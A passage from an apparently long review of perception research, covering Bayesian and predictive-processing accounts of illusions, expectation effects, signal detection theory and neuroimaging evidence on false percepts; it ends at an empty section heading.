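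People with schizophrenia are less susceptible to the hollow-mask illusion, as if their priors were weak, yet the theory attributes their hallucinations to strong priors (Litwin and Miłkowski, 2020, *Unification by Fiat*). Some proponents reply that low-level perceptual priors are weak in schizophrenia and higher-level beliefs compensate. Litwin and Miłkowski object that in predictive processing the higher levels are supposed to hold the more general and lasting regularities. An expectation about faces learned over a lifetime should therefore be at a higher level than a recently learned association, but these models place it lower.

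### The dress

In February 2015 a photograph of a dress became famous because people looking at the same screen disagreed about its colours. The dress itself was black and blue. *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* (Wallisch, 2017) surveyed 13,417 people online in two rounds a year apart. In the first, 59 per cent remembered initially seeing the dress as white and gold and 27 per cent as black and blue. In the second, the figures were 56 and 31 per cent.

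The light a fabric reflects depends on both the fabric and the lighting. The visual system normally discounts the colour of the lighting, so a white shirt looks white at noon and by candlelight. The photograph contains conflicting clues about the lighting. People whose visual system assumes bluish daylight or shadow will discount blue and see white and gold, while those whose visual system assumes a yellowish bulb will discount yellow and see black and blue.

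The survey answers fitted this explanation. The proportion who saw white and gold varied by about 20 percentage points in the first round and 40 in the second, depending on whether people thought the dress was in shadow. Live Science's *Remember 'The Dress'?* reports that four out of five people who assumed a shadow saw white and gold. Gender had only a small and unreliable effect.

But people judged the lighting after they had seen the dress. Someone who sees a white dress in a bluish picture may well conclude that it must be in shadow, in which case the percept produced the assumption. Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner (2017), in *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, used a less direct measure. They inserted a sphere into the photograph and asked people to adjust it until it looked like a white ball in that scene. When the sphere was in the foreground, people who saw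 a white dress tended to make it bluer. This shows that the perceived lighting and the perceived dress go together, but it doesn't show which came first, because these people had also already seen the dress.

Sleeping habits are better evidence here, because how people see the dress is unlikely to affect when they get up. Wallisch reasoned that early risers have spent more of their lives in daylight and night owls more in yellowish artificial light. As he predicted, early risers were more likely to see white and gold, and the difference was larger between strong early and late types than between moderate ones. The pattern recurred in the second round. Night owls were also more likely to assume artificial light. But sleeping habits are only a rough stand-in for the light a person has seen, and the participants were recalling a first impression from up to a year earlier, after long public discussion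 of the picture.

### The size-weight illusion

If people lift two boxes of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. This is a problem for the theory, because larger things usually weigh more. Suppose someone expects the larger box to weigh twice as much, but the signals from their hand indicate that the boxes weigh the same. Any weighted average of the expectation and the signals should make the larger box feel somewhat heavier. Some researchers have therefore called the illusion "anti-Bayesian".

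In *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, Peters and colleagues (2016) replied that the simple prior leaves out density. They asked 30 people to lift pairs of cubes with identical handles and say how heavy the second felt if the first counted as 10. The cubes were about 5 to 15 centimetres wide, and the two in a pair always weighed the same. The illusion grew with the difference in size and was larger for heavier pairs.

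In their model, the perceptual system compares three hypotheses: that the cubes are equally dense, that the smaller is denser, and that the larger is denser. Their starting probabilities are 80, 15 and 5 per cent. If the cubes were equally dense, the larger would be much heavier. But the hand senses equal weights, so support shifts from the first hypothesis to the second. Under the second hypothesis, as the model defines it, the system expects the smaller cube to outweigh the larger. Combining that expectation with the equal signals from the hand makes the smaller cube feel heavier.

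The model closely reproduced the size of the illusion, and Peters and colleagues report that it still produces an illusion over a wide range of settings. They had earlier data on the densities of everyday objects, but raised the probability of equal density because the cubes appeared to be made of the same material. This adjustment is reasonable, but critics complain about this kind of freedom.

*Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics* offers a different reply, in which the nervous system distinguishes common combinations of size and weight more finely than rare ones. Noise then has an uneven effect, which can push an estimate away from the expected weight instead of towards it. The researchers estimated how size and weight go together in everyday objects, and found that people's precision in judging weight varied accordingly. They could predict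 the size of the illusion from this.

### Just-so stories

The simple prior would have explained the smaller box feeling lighter, but it feels heavier, and there are now two more elaborate Bayesian explanations for that. Bowers and Davis argue in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that this flexibility is general, because modellers can alter the prior, the likelihood or the assumed penalties for different errors until the model fits. If the data had been different, they would have produced a different model. Modellers also seldom check whether a simpler, non-Bayesian rule would do as well. People who are good but not optimal at a task often behave much like people who are optimal, so Bayesian and non-Bayesian theories make similar predictions.

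Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building models, and that in any science only particular models can be falsified, not frameworks. They deny that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than other models of the mind, and say the assumptions are just easier to see. Researchers can also estimate a prior from separate data, or test the model's new predictions. Bowers and Davis (2012) answer that in practice modellers treat a successful fit as evidence that people are near-optimal, although the analysis had to assume this from the start.

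The defence is sound, but it applies only to models that have passed such a test. The light-from-above model does best, because researchers measured the prior in each person, tried to shift it in a chosen direction, and got the shift they predicted. The efficient-coding account of the size-weight illusion also does fairly well, since it relies on measured statistics of objects and a separate measure of precision. The density model is partly constrained by such statistics and partly adjusted to the task.

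Sleeping habits, a rough substitute for the prior, successfully predicted differences in the colours people saw in the dress, but these surveys have not yet shown that changing a person's exposure to light changes the colours they see. The slow-motion model is more credible because it explains many effects with one parameter, but in 2002 its prior was an assumption. Weiss and colleagues suggested testing it by measuring how fast things move in the world, and by checking whether people who greatly underestimate the speed of faint stripes are also more prone to the related illusions of direction. The hollow mask, the most familiar of the five examples, has the weakest support by this standard.

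Litwin and Miłkowski extend the complaint to predictive processing as a whole. They think Bayesian models are at least quantitative, whereas many predictive-processing accounts only redescribe a phenomenon in new vocabulary. Van Elk and Aleman, for example, attribute religious visions to imprecise low-level priors and a compensating reliance on religious beliefs, but Litwin and Miłkowski found no specific, testable hypothesis in their paper. They also warn against what they call the consistency fallacy, in which researchers count a result as support for a theory because the theory allows it, even if the result isn't evidence against the alternatives.

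### Lifelong priors and recent beliefs

Even the well-tested priors differ from the beliefs that might lie behind a strange sighting. People learn over a lifetime how light falls and how size relates to weight, though evolution may have supplied some of this knowledge, and most could not report that they hold such assumptions. In *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017) describe people's assumptions about the dress's lighting as implicit and compare them to unconscious inferences.

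Like the hollow-mask illusion, the size-weight illusion persists even when people are corrected. *Size Matters*, a study of the illusion, notes that it remains after long practice with the objects, and even when lifters are told that the weights are equal. Peters and colleagues add that people soon adjust the force of their lift to the true weight, but the smaller object still feels heavier.

The dress may be an exception. People who said they had known its real colours when they first saw it were more likely to see black and blue. But few participants said this, and they were reporting from memory. Some who had seen black and blue from the start may later have believed that they had already known the real colours.

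The light-from-above experiments give the best indication of what it takes to change a long-standing prior. On the first day, observers completed nearly 450 training trials in a three-hour session. A third group of 11 had both touch and a continuous three-dimensional view. This gave them more information than touch alone, but they showed no significant learning that day. Adams and colleagues concluded that observers learn best when they first see the shape wrongly and then have to correct it. The continuous view had prevented that mistake. The effect of the training was still measurable in the laboratory a week later, although the observers had spent the week under ordinary, mostly overhead light. They had apparently learned a new rule for the laboratory and kept the old one elsewhere.

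Someone who read about strange aircraft last week has had no comparable training. They can't reach the lights they see in the sky, and usually nothing corrects their first impression.

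## Experiments on ordinary observers

Experimenters can create some expectations much faster than they can retrain the assumption about where light comes from. They can show people a word on a screen to indicate which picture will probably come next, or teach them over a few hundred trials which direction of movement is most common. Because experimenters choose both the expectation and the stimulus, they can change one while keeping the other the same.

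### Expected pictures appear sooner

Pinto, van Gaal and colleagues (2015), in *Expectations accelerate entry of visual stimuli into awareness*, used flash suppression to time when a hidden picture becomes visible. They faded out changing patterns in front of one eye over 6.5 seconds while fading in a photograph of a face or a house in front of the other. Before each trial, participants read the word "face", "house" or "neutral". After "face", a face appeared on 74 per cent of trials, a house on 10 per cent and nothing on 16 per cent. Participants pressed the space bar as soon as they saw any picture.

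The 37 people in the analysis responded sooner to expected pictures than to unexpected ones. In a second experiment, 32 people pressed one key for a face or a house and another for anything else, such as an animal. They too responded sooner to expected pictures. Faces and houses shared a key, so the cue can't have worked by getting the right finger ready.

A symbol with no natural link to faces or houses, such as a square, also sped up responses to the picture it predicted. Another group saw the words "face" and "house" but knew that they predicted nothing, and over the whole session these words made no significant difference. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the effect comes from expecting a picture, not from a long-standing association between the word and the picture. Their own data make this less certain, because the unpredictive words did help in the first 30 trials, and predictive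 symbols did not help significantly more than unpredictive words.

The effects were also smaller than they look in the paper, which mostly reports values of Cohen's d (a difference divided by its typical scatter) between 0.84 and 1.55. These values match a formula for comparing two separate groups, but every participant saw both expected and unexpected pictures. Dividing the average difference by its scatter across people gives about 0.4 to 0.8, still a moderate effect.

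People may press sooner without seeing the picture sooner. A hidden picture often emerges in pieces, and someone who expects a face might respond to a curved edge that they would otherwise have watched a little longer. The cues did not significantly increase false alarms on trials without a picture, which is evidence against a general eagerness to press. But those trials had no fragments of a face or house to respond to, so they can't show whether a cue made people readier to accept fragments of the picture they expected. Pinto and colleagues accept that a subtle bias of this kind could have contributed.

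Other experiments with hidden pictures have found that surprising ones become visible sooner. In earlier work, odd scenes, such as someone putting a chessboard in an oven, had this advantage over normal ones, such as someone putting in a plate of cookies. But a chessboard and a plate of cookies also differ in simple visual features, which could explain the result. *Surprising Threats Accelerate Conscious Perception* (2022) reports an advantage for unexpected fearful faces.

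### Words and hidden pictures

Lupyan and Ward (2013), in *Language can boost otherwise unseen objects into visual awareness*, played a spoken word before showing pictures hidden in a similar way. People detected a picture of a zebra more reliably, and responded to it faster, after hearing "zebra" than after hearing the name of something else. Forder, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Colour Terms Affect Detection of Colour and Colour-Associated Objects*, repeated the experiment and extended it to colour words.

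Paffen, Sahakian and colleagues (2021), in *Unpredictive linguistic verbal cues accelerate congruent visual targets into awareness*, noticed that in both studies, whenever a picture was present, it matched the word 80 per cent of the time. This was a problem because it gave participants good reason to keep the word in mind, and several other experiments had shown that people become aware of something hidden sooner if it matches what they are holding in memory. Lupyan and Ward had removed this incentive in one of their experiments, using circles and squares. Matching words still improved detection but no longer made people faster.

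Paffen and colleagues used words that gave no useful information. Participants heard "red", "green" or "blue" in Dutch while a hidden disc in one of these colours gradually appeared. They had to report whether the disc was on the left or the right, which the word did not indicate, and the word matched the disc's colour on only a third of trials. The 18 people in the analysis were on average 69 milliseconds faster when the word matched, out of a typical response time of about 1.4 seconds. The difference varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 99 milliseconds, so the standardised effect is about 0.7. The researchers had decided to keep adding participants until the evidence was strong one way or the other, which tends to make an effect look somewhat larger than it is.

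This fits poorly with the result for unpredictive words in the face and house experiment. The designs differ in many ways, and the benefit may fade as people learn that the words are useless, as it seems to have done in that experiment after the first 30 trials. If so, a word can help someone see a hidden thing even when they have no reason to expect it. Part of the effect in the other studies may then come from association or memory rather than a prior about what is likely.

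### Motion on an empty screen

Participants who see a cue before every trial can easily guess what the experimenter is interested in. Chalk, Seitz and Seriès did not tell their participants what to expect in *Rapidly learned stimulus expectations alter perception of motion* (2010). Twenty people watched faint dots drift across a screen, turned a bar to indicate the direction, and then moved a cursor to "dots" or "no dots". Two directions, 64 degrees apart, came up much more often than the others. On nearly 30 per cent of trials there were no dots, but the bar still appeared. Each person completed 1,700 trials over two days, and the researchers analysed the results of the 12 who had performed well enough on the clearest dots.

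On average, these 12 people reported dots and gave a direction on 46 of the blank trials in the analysis, or about 11 per cent. Their answers clustered around the two common directions, where they were typically 2.7 times as frequent as they would have been if spread evenly. People also often set the bar on blank trials but then answered "no dots". On those trials the figure was only 1.28 and not statistically significant, so the clustering was not just a habit of turning the bar to a favourite position. It appeared within 200 trials and remained when the researchers left out every trial that came straight after dots moving in a common direction.

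The learned expectation also affected people's responses to real dots. They judged the direction of motion to be closer to the common directions than it was. They also detected 71.5 per cent of the dots that moved in a common direction, compared with 64.2 per cent of the others.

Chalk and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to these judgements that combined a learned prior with noisy evidence on every trial. For most participants, it did better than several models in which people sometimes ignored the evidence and picked a common direction, and it had fewer adjustable parameters (4 instead of 8 to 14). An extended version, fitted only to trials with dots, predicted the average pattern of answers on blank trials well, and had some success in predicting the individual patterns of 8 of the 12 participants.

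Chalk and colleagues describe the reports on blank trials as hallucinations, and so does *Autistic traits, but not schizotypy, predict increased weighting of sensory information* (2018), which used the same task. But Chalk and colleagues concede that participants' answers may have changed without any change in what they saw. Participants had a reason to answer differently, because the screen displayed their average error in judging direction after every 20 trials, and someone who was unsure could reduce that error by shifting their answers towards the common directions.

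### Two-tone pictures

The black and white blotches that Seth describes are called Mooney images, after Craig Mooney, who used pictures of this kind in the 1950s. In the usual experiment, viewers try to identify what the blotches show before and after they see the original photograph.

Viewers' ability to name the object the second time is weak evidence that they see the image differently, because the photograph has just shown them what the object is. Tasks that this knowledge doesn't help with provide better evidence. Teufel, Dakin and Fletcher (2018), in *Prior object-knowledge sharpens properties of early visual feature-detectors*, tested how well people perceived small local features of such images. Once viewers knew what the object was, they did better with features that fitted it but not with features that didn't. Learning the object's name alone is unlikely to produce this selective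 improvement.

Of the effects in these experiments, I find this one the most convincing as a change in appearance, partly because anyone can try it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Researchers can use signal detection theory to describe yes-or-no answers like those in the dots experiment. Suppose a woman looks at 200 noisy images, half of which contain a faint striped pattern. She says "yes" to 80 of the 100 images with the pattern and to 20 of the 100 without it. Her hit rate is 80 per cent and her false-alarm rate is 20 per cent.

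The theory assumes that each image gives her some amount of internal evidence for the pattern. The amount varies from image to image in a bell curve, and the average is higher when the pattern is there. She says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the point halfway between them. The standard formulas, as *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* gives them, are

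d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0.84 for 80 per cent and −0.84 for 20 per cent, so the woman's d′ is about 1.68 and her c is 0.

Now suppose a cue tells her before each image that the pattern is likely, and her hits rise to 90 per cent and her false alarms to 34 per cent. The z values are now 1.28 and −0.41, which give a d′ of about 1.69 and a c of about −0.43. She says "yes" on less evidence, but she is no better at telling images with the pattern from images without it.

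Lowering the cutoff can be sensible. To make as few mistakes as possible, an ideal observer says "yes" when the evidence and the frequency of the pattern together make its presence more likely than not. If half the images contain the pattern, the best cutoff is halfway, at 0. If the pattern is more common, the best cutoff is lower by the natural logarithm of the odds, divided by d′. For a shift of 0.43 and a d′ of 1.69, the logarithm is about 0.73 and the odds are about 2.1 to 1. The woman has therefore behaved as an ideal observer would if the chance of a pattern had risen from 50 per cent to about 68 per cent.

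### Seeing or answering

Many researchers would say that the cue changed the woman's answers but not what she saw. Firestone and Scholl draw the same distinction between perception and judgement in their review, and their critique applies to any experiment that measures only how often people say "yes".

A Bayesian would expect the same numbers even if the observer's experience had changed. The cue raises the probability she assigns to a pattern on every trial, including those without one. If what she consciously sees reflects the posterior, every image will look more striped to her, even a blank one. The table compares the two explanations, with evidence in standard deviations.

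| | Cutoff | Average evidence without the pattern | Average evidence with the pattern | False alarms | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cue | 0.84 | 0 | 1.68 | 20% | 80% |
| After the cue, if she answers differently | 0.41 | 0 | 1.68 | 34% | 90% |
| After the cue, if the images look different | 0.84 | 0.43 | 2.11 | 34% | 90% |

Lowering the cutoff by 0.43 produces the same answers as adding 0.43 to all the evidence. The measure c depends only on where the cutoff lies relative to the evidence, so it is −0.43 either way.

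Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, demonstrated this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards than if they point inwards. They simulated ten observers who judged whether lines were long or short, and programmed the tails to alter the perceived length by 13 per cent in one direction or the other. The cutoff for calling a line long stayed fixed, so the whole effect was perceptual, yet it appeared in c and not in d′.

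Witt and colleagues found researchers making the opposite inference in published work. If two discs move towards each other and cross, a sound at the moment they meet makes people more likely to report that the discs bounced. One team found that the sound changed c but not d′ and concluded that it had affected only people's decisions. By that reasoning, the tendency to report two flashes when two beeps accompany a single flash would not be perceptual either. Witt and colleagues calculated a d′ of about 0.83 with one beep and 0.73 with two, but a large difference in c. Yet other experiments provide convincing evidence that people really do see the second flash. *Who's afraid of response bias?* similarly warns that a fixation on avoiding criterion effects can mislead researchers who study consciousness.

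So a shift in c isn't evidence for or against a change in experience. In *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, Bang and Rahnev (2017) found evidence that the shift comes from the decision. Their participants judged the average tilt of a series of striped patches, with a cue to the likely answer sometimes before the patches and sometimes after them. A cue that came afterwards was too late to change how the patches were processed, so it could affect only the decision. The later cues shifted c even more than the earlier ones, while d′ and the patches and features people relied on didn't differ.

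A change in decision-making could explain every effect of the early cues in this task, so the results do not require a change in perception, though they do not rule one out. Averaging the tilt of several patches also takes more deliberate judgement than noticing whether a face has appeared, so the finding may not apply to every kind of cue.

Results in d′ can be ambiguous too. Lupyan and Ward found that matching words raised d′ compared with mismatched ones, but this need not mean that people saw better. On a trial with no picture, "zebra" neither matches nor mismatches anything, so the two conditions have the same false alarms and differ only in their hits. Someone who hears "zebra" and decides to accept any hint of stripes will have more hits for zebras than for pumpkins, and so a higher d′ for zebras, even if the word hasn't changed how either picture looks to them.

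### Attempts to tell them apart

People's confidence may help show whether an expectation changes what they see or only what they report. Suppose a man judges whether dots are drifting left or right, and an expectation makes him say "right" more often. If the expectation makes dots that drift slightly left look as if they drift neither way, he should feel least sure about those dots. If he only says "right" when in doubt, he should still feel least sure about dots that really drift neither way. Gallagher, Suddendorf and Arnold (2019), in *Confidence as a diagnostic tool for perceptual aftereffects*, found that a response bias affected people's choices and their confidence differently. The test works less well for expectations, because a man who has good reason to think that most dots move right should be more confident when he answers "right", whatever the dots look like.

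*Dynamic predictive templates in perception* (Weilnhammer, Murai and Whitney, 2024) examines what triggers false alarms. In the study, 22 people looked for faint, nearly vertical stripes in images of random visual noise. They were more likely to report stripes in images that, by chance, contained slightly more vertical structure. They were also more likely to do so after a trial with high-contrast stripes. The researchers conclude that people perceived something specific when they gave a false alarm, because random button presses would not have depended on the direction of the noise.

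I think this conclusion is too strong. The result rules out random presses, but signal detection theory predicts the same result even if perception doesn't change. False alarms happen when noise resembles the signal enough to exceed the cutoff. Someone looking for vertical stripes with a fixed cutoff would therefore make most of their false alarms when the noise looks most vertical.

Weilnhammer and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each session into periods when answers followed the image and periods when they mostly followed the person's previous answer. People spent about 29 per cent of their time in the second state and switched states roughly every two minutes. False alarms were about 10 percentage points more common in the second state, which could just mean that people were repeating themselves. But the noise that led them to say "yes" was also biased towards the orientation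 of the stripes on the previous trial, which repeating an answer would not explain. Recent experience had apparently changed which patterns people treated as evidence of stripes. It is still uncertain whether it also changed how the noise looked, because participants only reported whether stripes were present.

Brain recordings might show whether expectation affects early sensory processing, but the results so far conflict. *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure* (2024) reports an effect that grew with practice, but *Limited Evidence for Probabilistic Cueing Effects on Grating‐Evoked Event‐Related Potentials* (2025) found no reliable effect.

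People might also confuse what they imagine with what they see. In *An experimental study of imagination* (1910), Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to look at a screen and imagine an object, such as a banana, while she secretly projected a faint picture of it. Participants generally mistook the picture for something they had imagined. This is the reverse of a hallucination, and it suggests that people cannot always tell a mental image from a weak sensory signal.

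Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, returned to the question with several hundred people online. Participants imagined stripes while looking at visual noise in which faint real stripes could appear. They were more likely to report real stripes if they had been imagining stripes with the same tilt. Dijkstra and Fleming propose that the brain adds imagined and sensory signals together and treats the total as real if it exceeds a threshold. This would be the third row in the table above, in which the evidence increases while the cutoff stays the same. It would also explain how an expectation could lead to a false percept even in people who answer carefully, if they imagine what they expect vividly enough.

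Some evidence suggests that mental imagery contributes to the effects of words. Lupyan and Spivey (2010), in *Making the Invisible Visible*, found that hearing a word helped people detect an otherwise invisible stimulus, especially people with more vivid mental imagery. When participants didn't know where the stimulus would appear, the word helped just as much, but the benefit was no longer related to imagery, so imagery can't be the whole explanation. A preview of the stimulus did not help in the same way, although it would seem to be a better guide to the stimulus's appearance than a word.

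### Faint stimuli and clear ones

The effects are largest when the stimulus is weak or ambiguous. In their fourth experiment, Pinto and colleagues compared hidden and clear pictures in the same 38 people, using the same task. When changing patterns hid the pictures, people again saw expected ones sooner. When the pictures appeared unhidden and at full strength, people responded no faster to expected ones than to unexpected ones. This is what the weighted average predicts, but the difference between the two conditions was only just significant, and people may already have been responding to the clear pictures as fast as they could.

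The dots experiment supports the same conclusion. Chalk and colleagues kept most of the dots close to the limit of visibility. When they divided these trials by contrast, people's judgements were more variable and more biased at the lower contrasts, but they had too few trials at each contrast to fit the Bayesian model properly.

When a clearly visible stimulus fits two interpretations equally well, even a slight preference is enough to determine which one people see. In *Learning What to See in a Changing World*, 31 people watched a sphere that could be seen as turning in either direction. They tended to see it turn the same way as on the last ambiguous trial, and trials that repeated the direction outnumbered those that reversed it by 45 percentage points. After a trial in which the direction was unmistakable, the difference was 29 points. Associations that people learned during the experiment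 also had an effect, of intermediate size.

Two sets of experiments from 2025 suggest that expectation does not always pull perception towards what people expect. In *Violated predictions enhance the representational fidelity of visual features in perception*, people watched striped patches that rotated by 30 degrees at each step, then had to reproduce the tilt of a final patch that broke the sequence. They responded faster and reproduced the tilt more precisely than people do after a random series. *The influence of temporal context on vision over multiple time scales* reports that people responded faster and more accurately to expected stimuli but remembered unexpected ones more precisely, and a further experiment gave the same results. The researchers suggest that one mechanism helps people respond quickly to what they expect, while another automatically picks out mismatches and records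 them in more detail. If they are right, people who can see a surprising object reasonably well may process it more closely, and may not mistake it for what they expected.

The effects were modest. Expectation shortened response times by a small fraction, raised detection of faint dots by about 7 percentage points, and left people reporting dots on about one blank trial in nine. The false reports were of simple dots or stripes that participants had been looking for all session and had already seen many times. An observer can easily detect a bright light in the night sky, but its distance, size and speed may be almost completely ambiguous, and those are the properties that expectation has most room to supply.

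## Brain recordings and interventions

Researchers cannot tell from button presses alone whether an expectation changes what people see or only how they answer, so they have looked for its effects in the brain. Signals from the eye pass through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus to the primary visual cortex (V1), then to the secondary visual cortex (V2) and on to areas that respond to whole objects. If expectation changes activity only in regions that handle decisions and movements, there is little reason to think it alters what people see. A change in V1 or V2 would be better evidence that it does.

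But V1 also receives signals from higher areas, so a change there half a second after a picture appears might result from the decision. Functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood, locates activity to within about a millimetre but blurs it over several seconds. EEG and MEG, which measure the brain's electrical and magnetic fields from outside the head, follow activity to the millisecond but locate it poorly.

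### Decoding an expected pattern

An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. Neurons in V1 respond most to edges at particular angles, so some voxels respond slightly more to stripes that tilt left and others to stripes that tilt right. Researchers show a volunteer both kinds many times, and a program called a classifier learns which voxels respond more to each tilt. It then predicts the tilt on new trials from the voxels' activity. If it is right 70 per cent of the time when chance is 50, the activity contains information about the tilt. The person may still be unaware of that information, and the rest of the brain may not use it.

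In 2012 Peter Kok, Floris de Lange and colleagues played people tones that predicted the tilt of the stripes they were about to see. According to *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning*, V1 responded less to expected tilts than to unexpected ones, but a classifier identified the expected tilts more accurately. People whose decoding improved more with expectation also improved more at telling similar tilts apart. In 2017 Kok and colleagues used MEG to decode the expected stripes before they appeared, but expectation did not change the strength of the response to the stripes themselves.

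A pattern that precedes the stimulus must come from inside the brain, and the cortical layer where it appears can suggest its route. Signals from the eye arrive mainly in the middle layers, while feedback from higher areas arrives mainly in the deep and superficial ones. Aitken, Menelaou and colleagues (2020), in *Prior expectations evoke stimulus-specific activity in the deep layers*, scanned 18 people with voxels 0.8 millimetres wide. One voxel can still straddle several layers, so they calculated how much of each layer it contained and used regression to separate the signals.

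A coloured dot indicated the tilt of the stripes participants should expect, but on a quarter of trials no stripes followed. On those trials, the deep layers of V1 showed activity specific to the expected tilt, but the middle and superficial layers did not. Real stripes produced tilt-specific activity in all three. The deep-layer activity was significant when participants were preparing to judge tilt but not when they were preparing to judge contrast, though the difference between the two tasks was not significant in any layer.

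So an expectation can apparently produce a specific pattern of activity in V1 while the eyes receive no matching input. It is unclear whether participants saw anything, because they had no task on the empty trials and nobody asked them what they saw. Aitken and colleagues note that mental imagery also activates the deep layers selectively, so people may have been picturing the stripes.

### False percepts in the middle layers

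In *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers* (Haarsma, Deveci and colleagues, 2023), 25 participants heard a high or low tone that predicted the tilt of faint stripes in visual noise, but half the trials contained only noise. After each trial, participants chose a tilt and rated their confidence that they had seen stripes. On 36 per cent of the noise-only trials, they said they had probably or certainly seen stripes.

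If the tones had caused these false percepts, the stripes people reported should usually have had the predicted tilt. They had that tilt 53 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from chance, and a few people who had worked out what the tones meant accounted for the small excess. The scans of V2 also showed the two tilts in different layers, with the tilt predicted by the tone in the deep and superficial layers and the tilt people confidently reported in the middle layers. When people were only guessing, no layer reflected their answer.

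Haarsma and colleagues conclude that false percepts can start with random activity in the pathway that carries signals from the eye. Another possible source is the noise images themselves. The researchers had filtered them to remove any hint of stripes, yet participants favoured one tilt for three of the four images, by as much as 71 per cent to 29. But the middle-layer result held in an analysis that gave each image equal weight, so a bias in the images probably does not explain it.

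The separation between layers is less clean than it sounds, because false percepts and cued expectations differed significantly only in the middle layers. The experiment also doesn't rule out every kind of prior. All the trials on the previous day had contained stripes, and in the scanner participants thought that only about 14 per cent of trials were pure noise. They therefore had good reason to expect stripes of some kind, which may have led them to mistake a chance fluctuation for real stripes. They also tended to report the same tilt as on the trial before. The experiment is, however, evidence against the idea that the tone supplied the content of the false percept.

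In a separate online group of 100 people, those who more often reported with high confidence seeing stripes when there were none also reported more severe hallucinations in everyday life. If the same mechanism produces both, some hallucinations may begin with a noisy signal, as Powers and colleagues propose for early psychosis.

### Sensory change or later decision

Researchers disagree about when these effects occur. *Prior Expectations of Motion Direction Modulate Early Sensory Processing* reports that sounds predicting the direction of moving dots shifted people's judgements towards that direction, even though people were unaware of the link. The sounds changed a low-level sensory signal, but only from about 150 milliseconds after the dots appeared, which is probably too late to affect the first sweep of activity from the eye.

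An EEG study by Rungratsameetaweemana and colleagues (2018) came to the opposite conclusion. Simon, Schachtner and Gallen (2019) explain in *Disentangling expectation from selective attention during perceptual decision making* that the participants learned regularities in the task without being told about them. These expectations had little effect on markers of early sensory processing, but later activity differed. That fits Bang and Rahnev's evidence that cues shift the criterion. However, the participants could not predict the exact image, so their visual systems had no particular pattern to prepare.

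Later experiments removed that limitation. In *Limited Evidence for Probabilistic Cueing Effects on Grating‐Evoked Event‐Related Potentials*, experimenters told 48 people that coloured rings predicted vertical or horizontal stripes with a probability of 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent, and gave them practice. Expectation made no difference to the size of the EEG response. A classifier did better with stripes that had a 10 per cent probability than with those at 90 per cent, but the other comparisons showed no substantial difference.

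Hu, Tran and Rideaux (2025), in *Multimodal evidence challenges the effectiveness of probabilistic cueing for establishing sensory expectations*, also found no effect of visual expectation on how precisely the EEG signal represented a tilt. Their 51 participants saw two lines whose tilt matched that of the next stimulus three times out of four, but nobody told them this. Pupils tend to widen when people are surprised, but the participants' pupils showed no sign of surprise at mismatches. The participants may never have formed the expectation, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about what expectations do. This explanation is less convincing for the experiment with coloured rings, where people knew the odds.

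Practice may explain part of the disagreement. *Limited Evidence for Probabilistic Cueing Effects* notes that macaques showed effects after weeks of learning sequences, but less consistently after shorter training. In *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure*, people prepared the expected movement from the earliest trials, but the sensory effect was subtle and emerged only after long exposure.

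### Weaker responses to expected stimuli

Predictive coding seems to imply that if neurons signal prediction errors, they should respond less to something expected, an effect called expectation suppression. Critics consider the evidence for predictions like this too thin for such an influential theory. Walsh, McGovern and colleagues (2020) examined that evidence in *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception*. Clark, a proponent of the theory, was a co-author.

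*Evaluating the evidence for expectation suppression in the visual system* (Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2021) identifies four other effects that can mimic expectation suppression: surprise, attention, novelty, and repetition or adaptation. Repetition is the easiest to overlook. If a person sees the same face ten times, the visual response usually weakens, but adaptation in the neurons could cause this without any prediction.

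Surprise also complicates the comparison. Suppose the response is 10 for an expected picture and 12 for an unexpected one. Expectation may have reduced the first response, or surprise may have increased the second. A neutral picture, one that people neither expect nor find surprising, can help to separate the two. If the response to it is also 10, expectation did not reduce the response. *Limited Evidence for Probabilistic Cueing Effects* concludes that the differences in fMRI studies generally arise because surprise increases the response. Changes in the pupils after a surprise can also affect fMRI signals and create a false error signal.

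Alink and Blank (2021), in *Can expectation suppression be explained by reduced attention to predictable stimuli?*, propose that the brain responds less to expected things because they attract less attention. *Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli* describes an fMRI experiment in which participants saw pairs of objects, the first of which predicted the second. When participants had to categorise the second object, their visual areas responded less to it if it was expected. This reduction did not occur when they instead had to classify a small character at the centre of the screen. Alink and Blank's explanation predicts this result, because participants would have paid little attention to the objects whether or not they were expected. But the brain may also need attention to make or check the prediction, and the experiment can't exclude that.

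Recordings from individual neurons also count against the simple version of predictive coding. *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking* describes experiments in which mice and monkeys saw sequences that ended in a change so often that the change became predictable. More than half of the neurons still responded mainly to the predictable change. When the researchers broke the overall pattern, only higher areas responded to the violation. The researchers also found no evidence that inhibitory neurons subtract predictions from incoming signals.

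### Large collaborative tests

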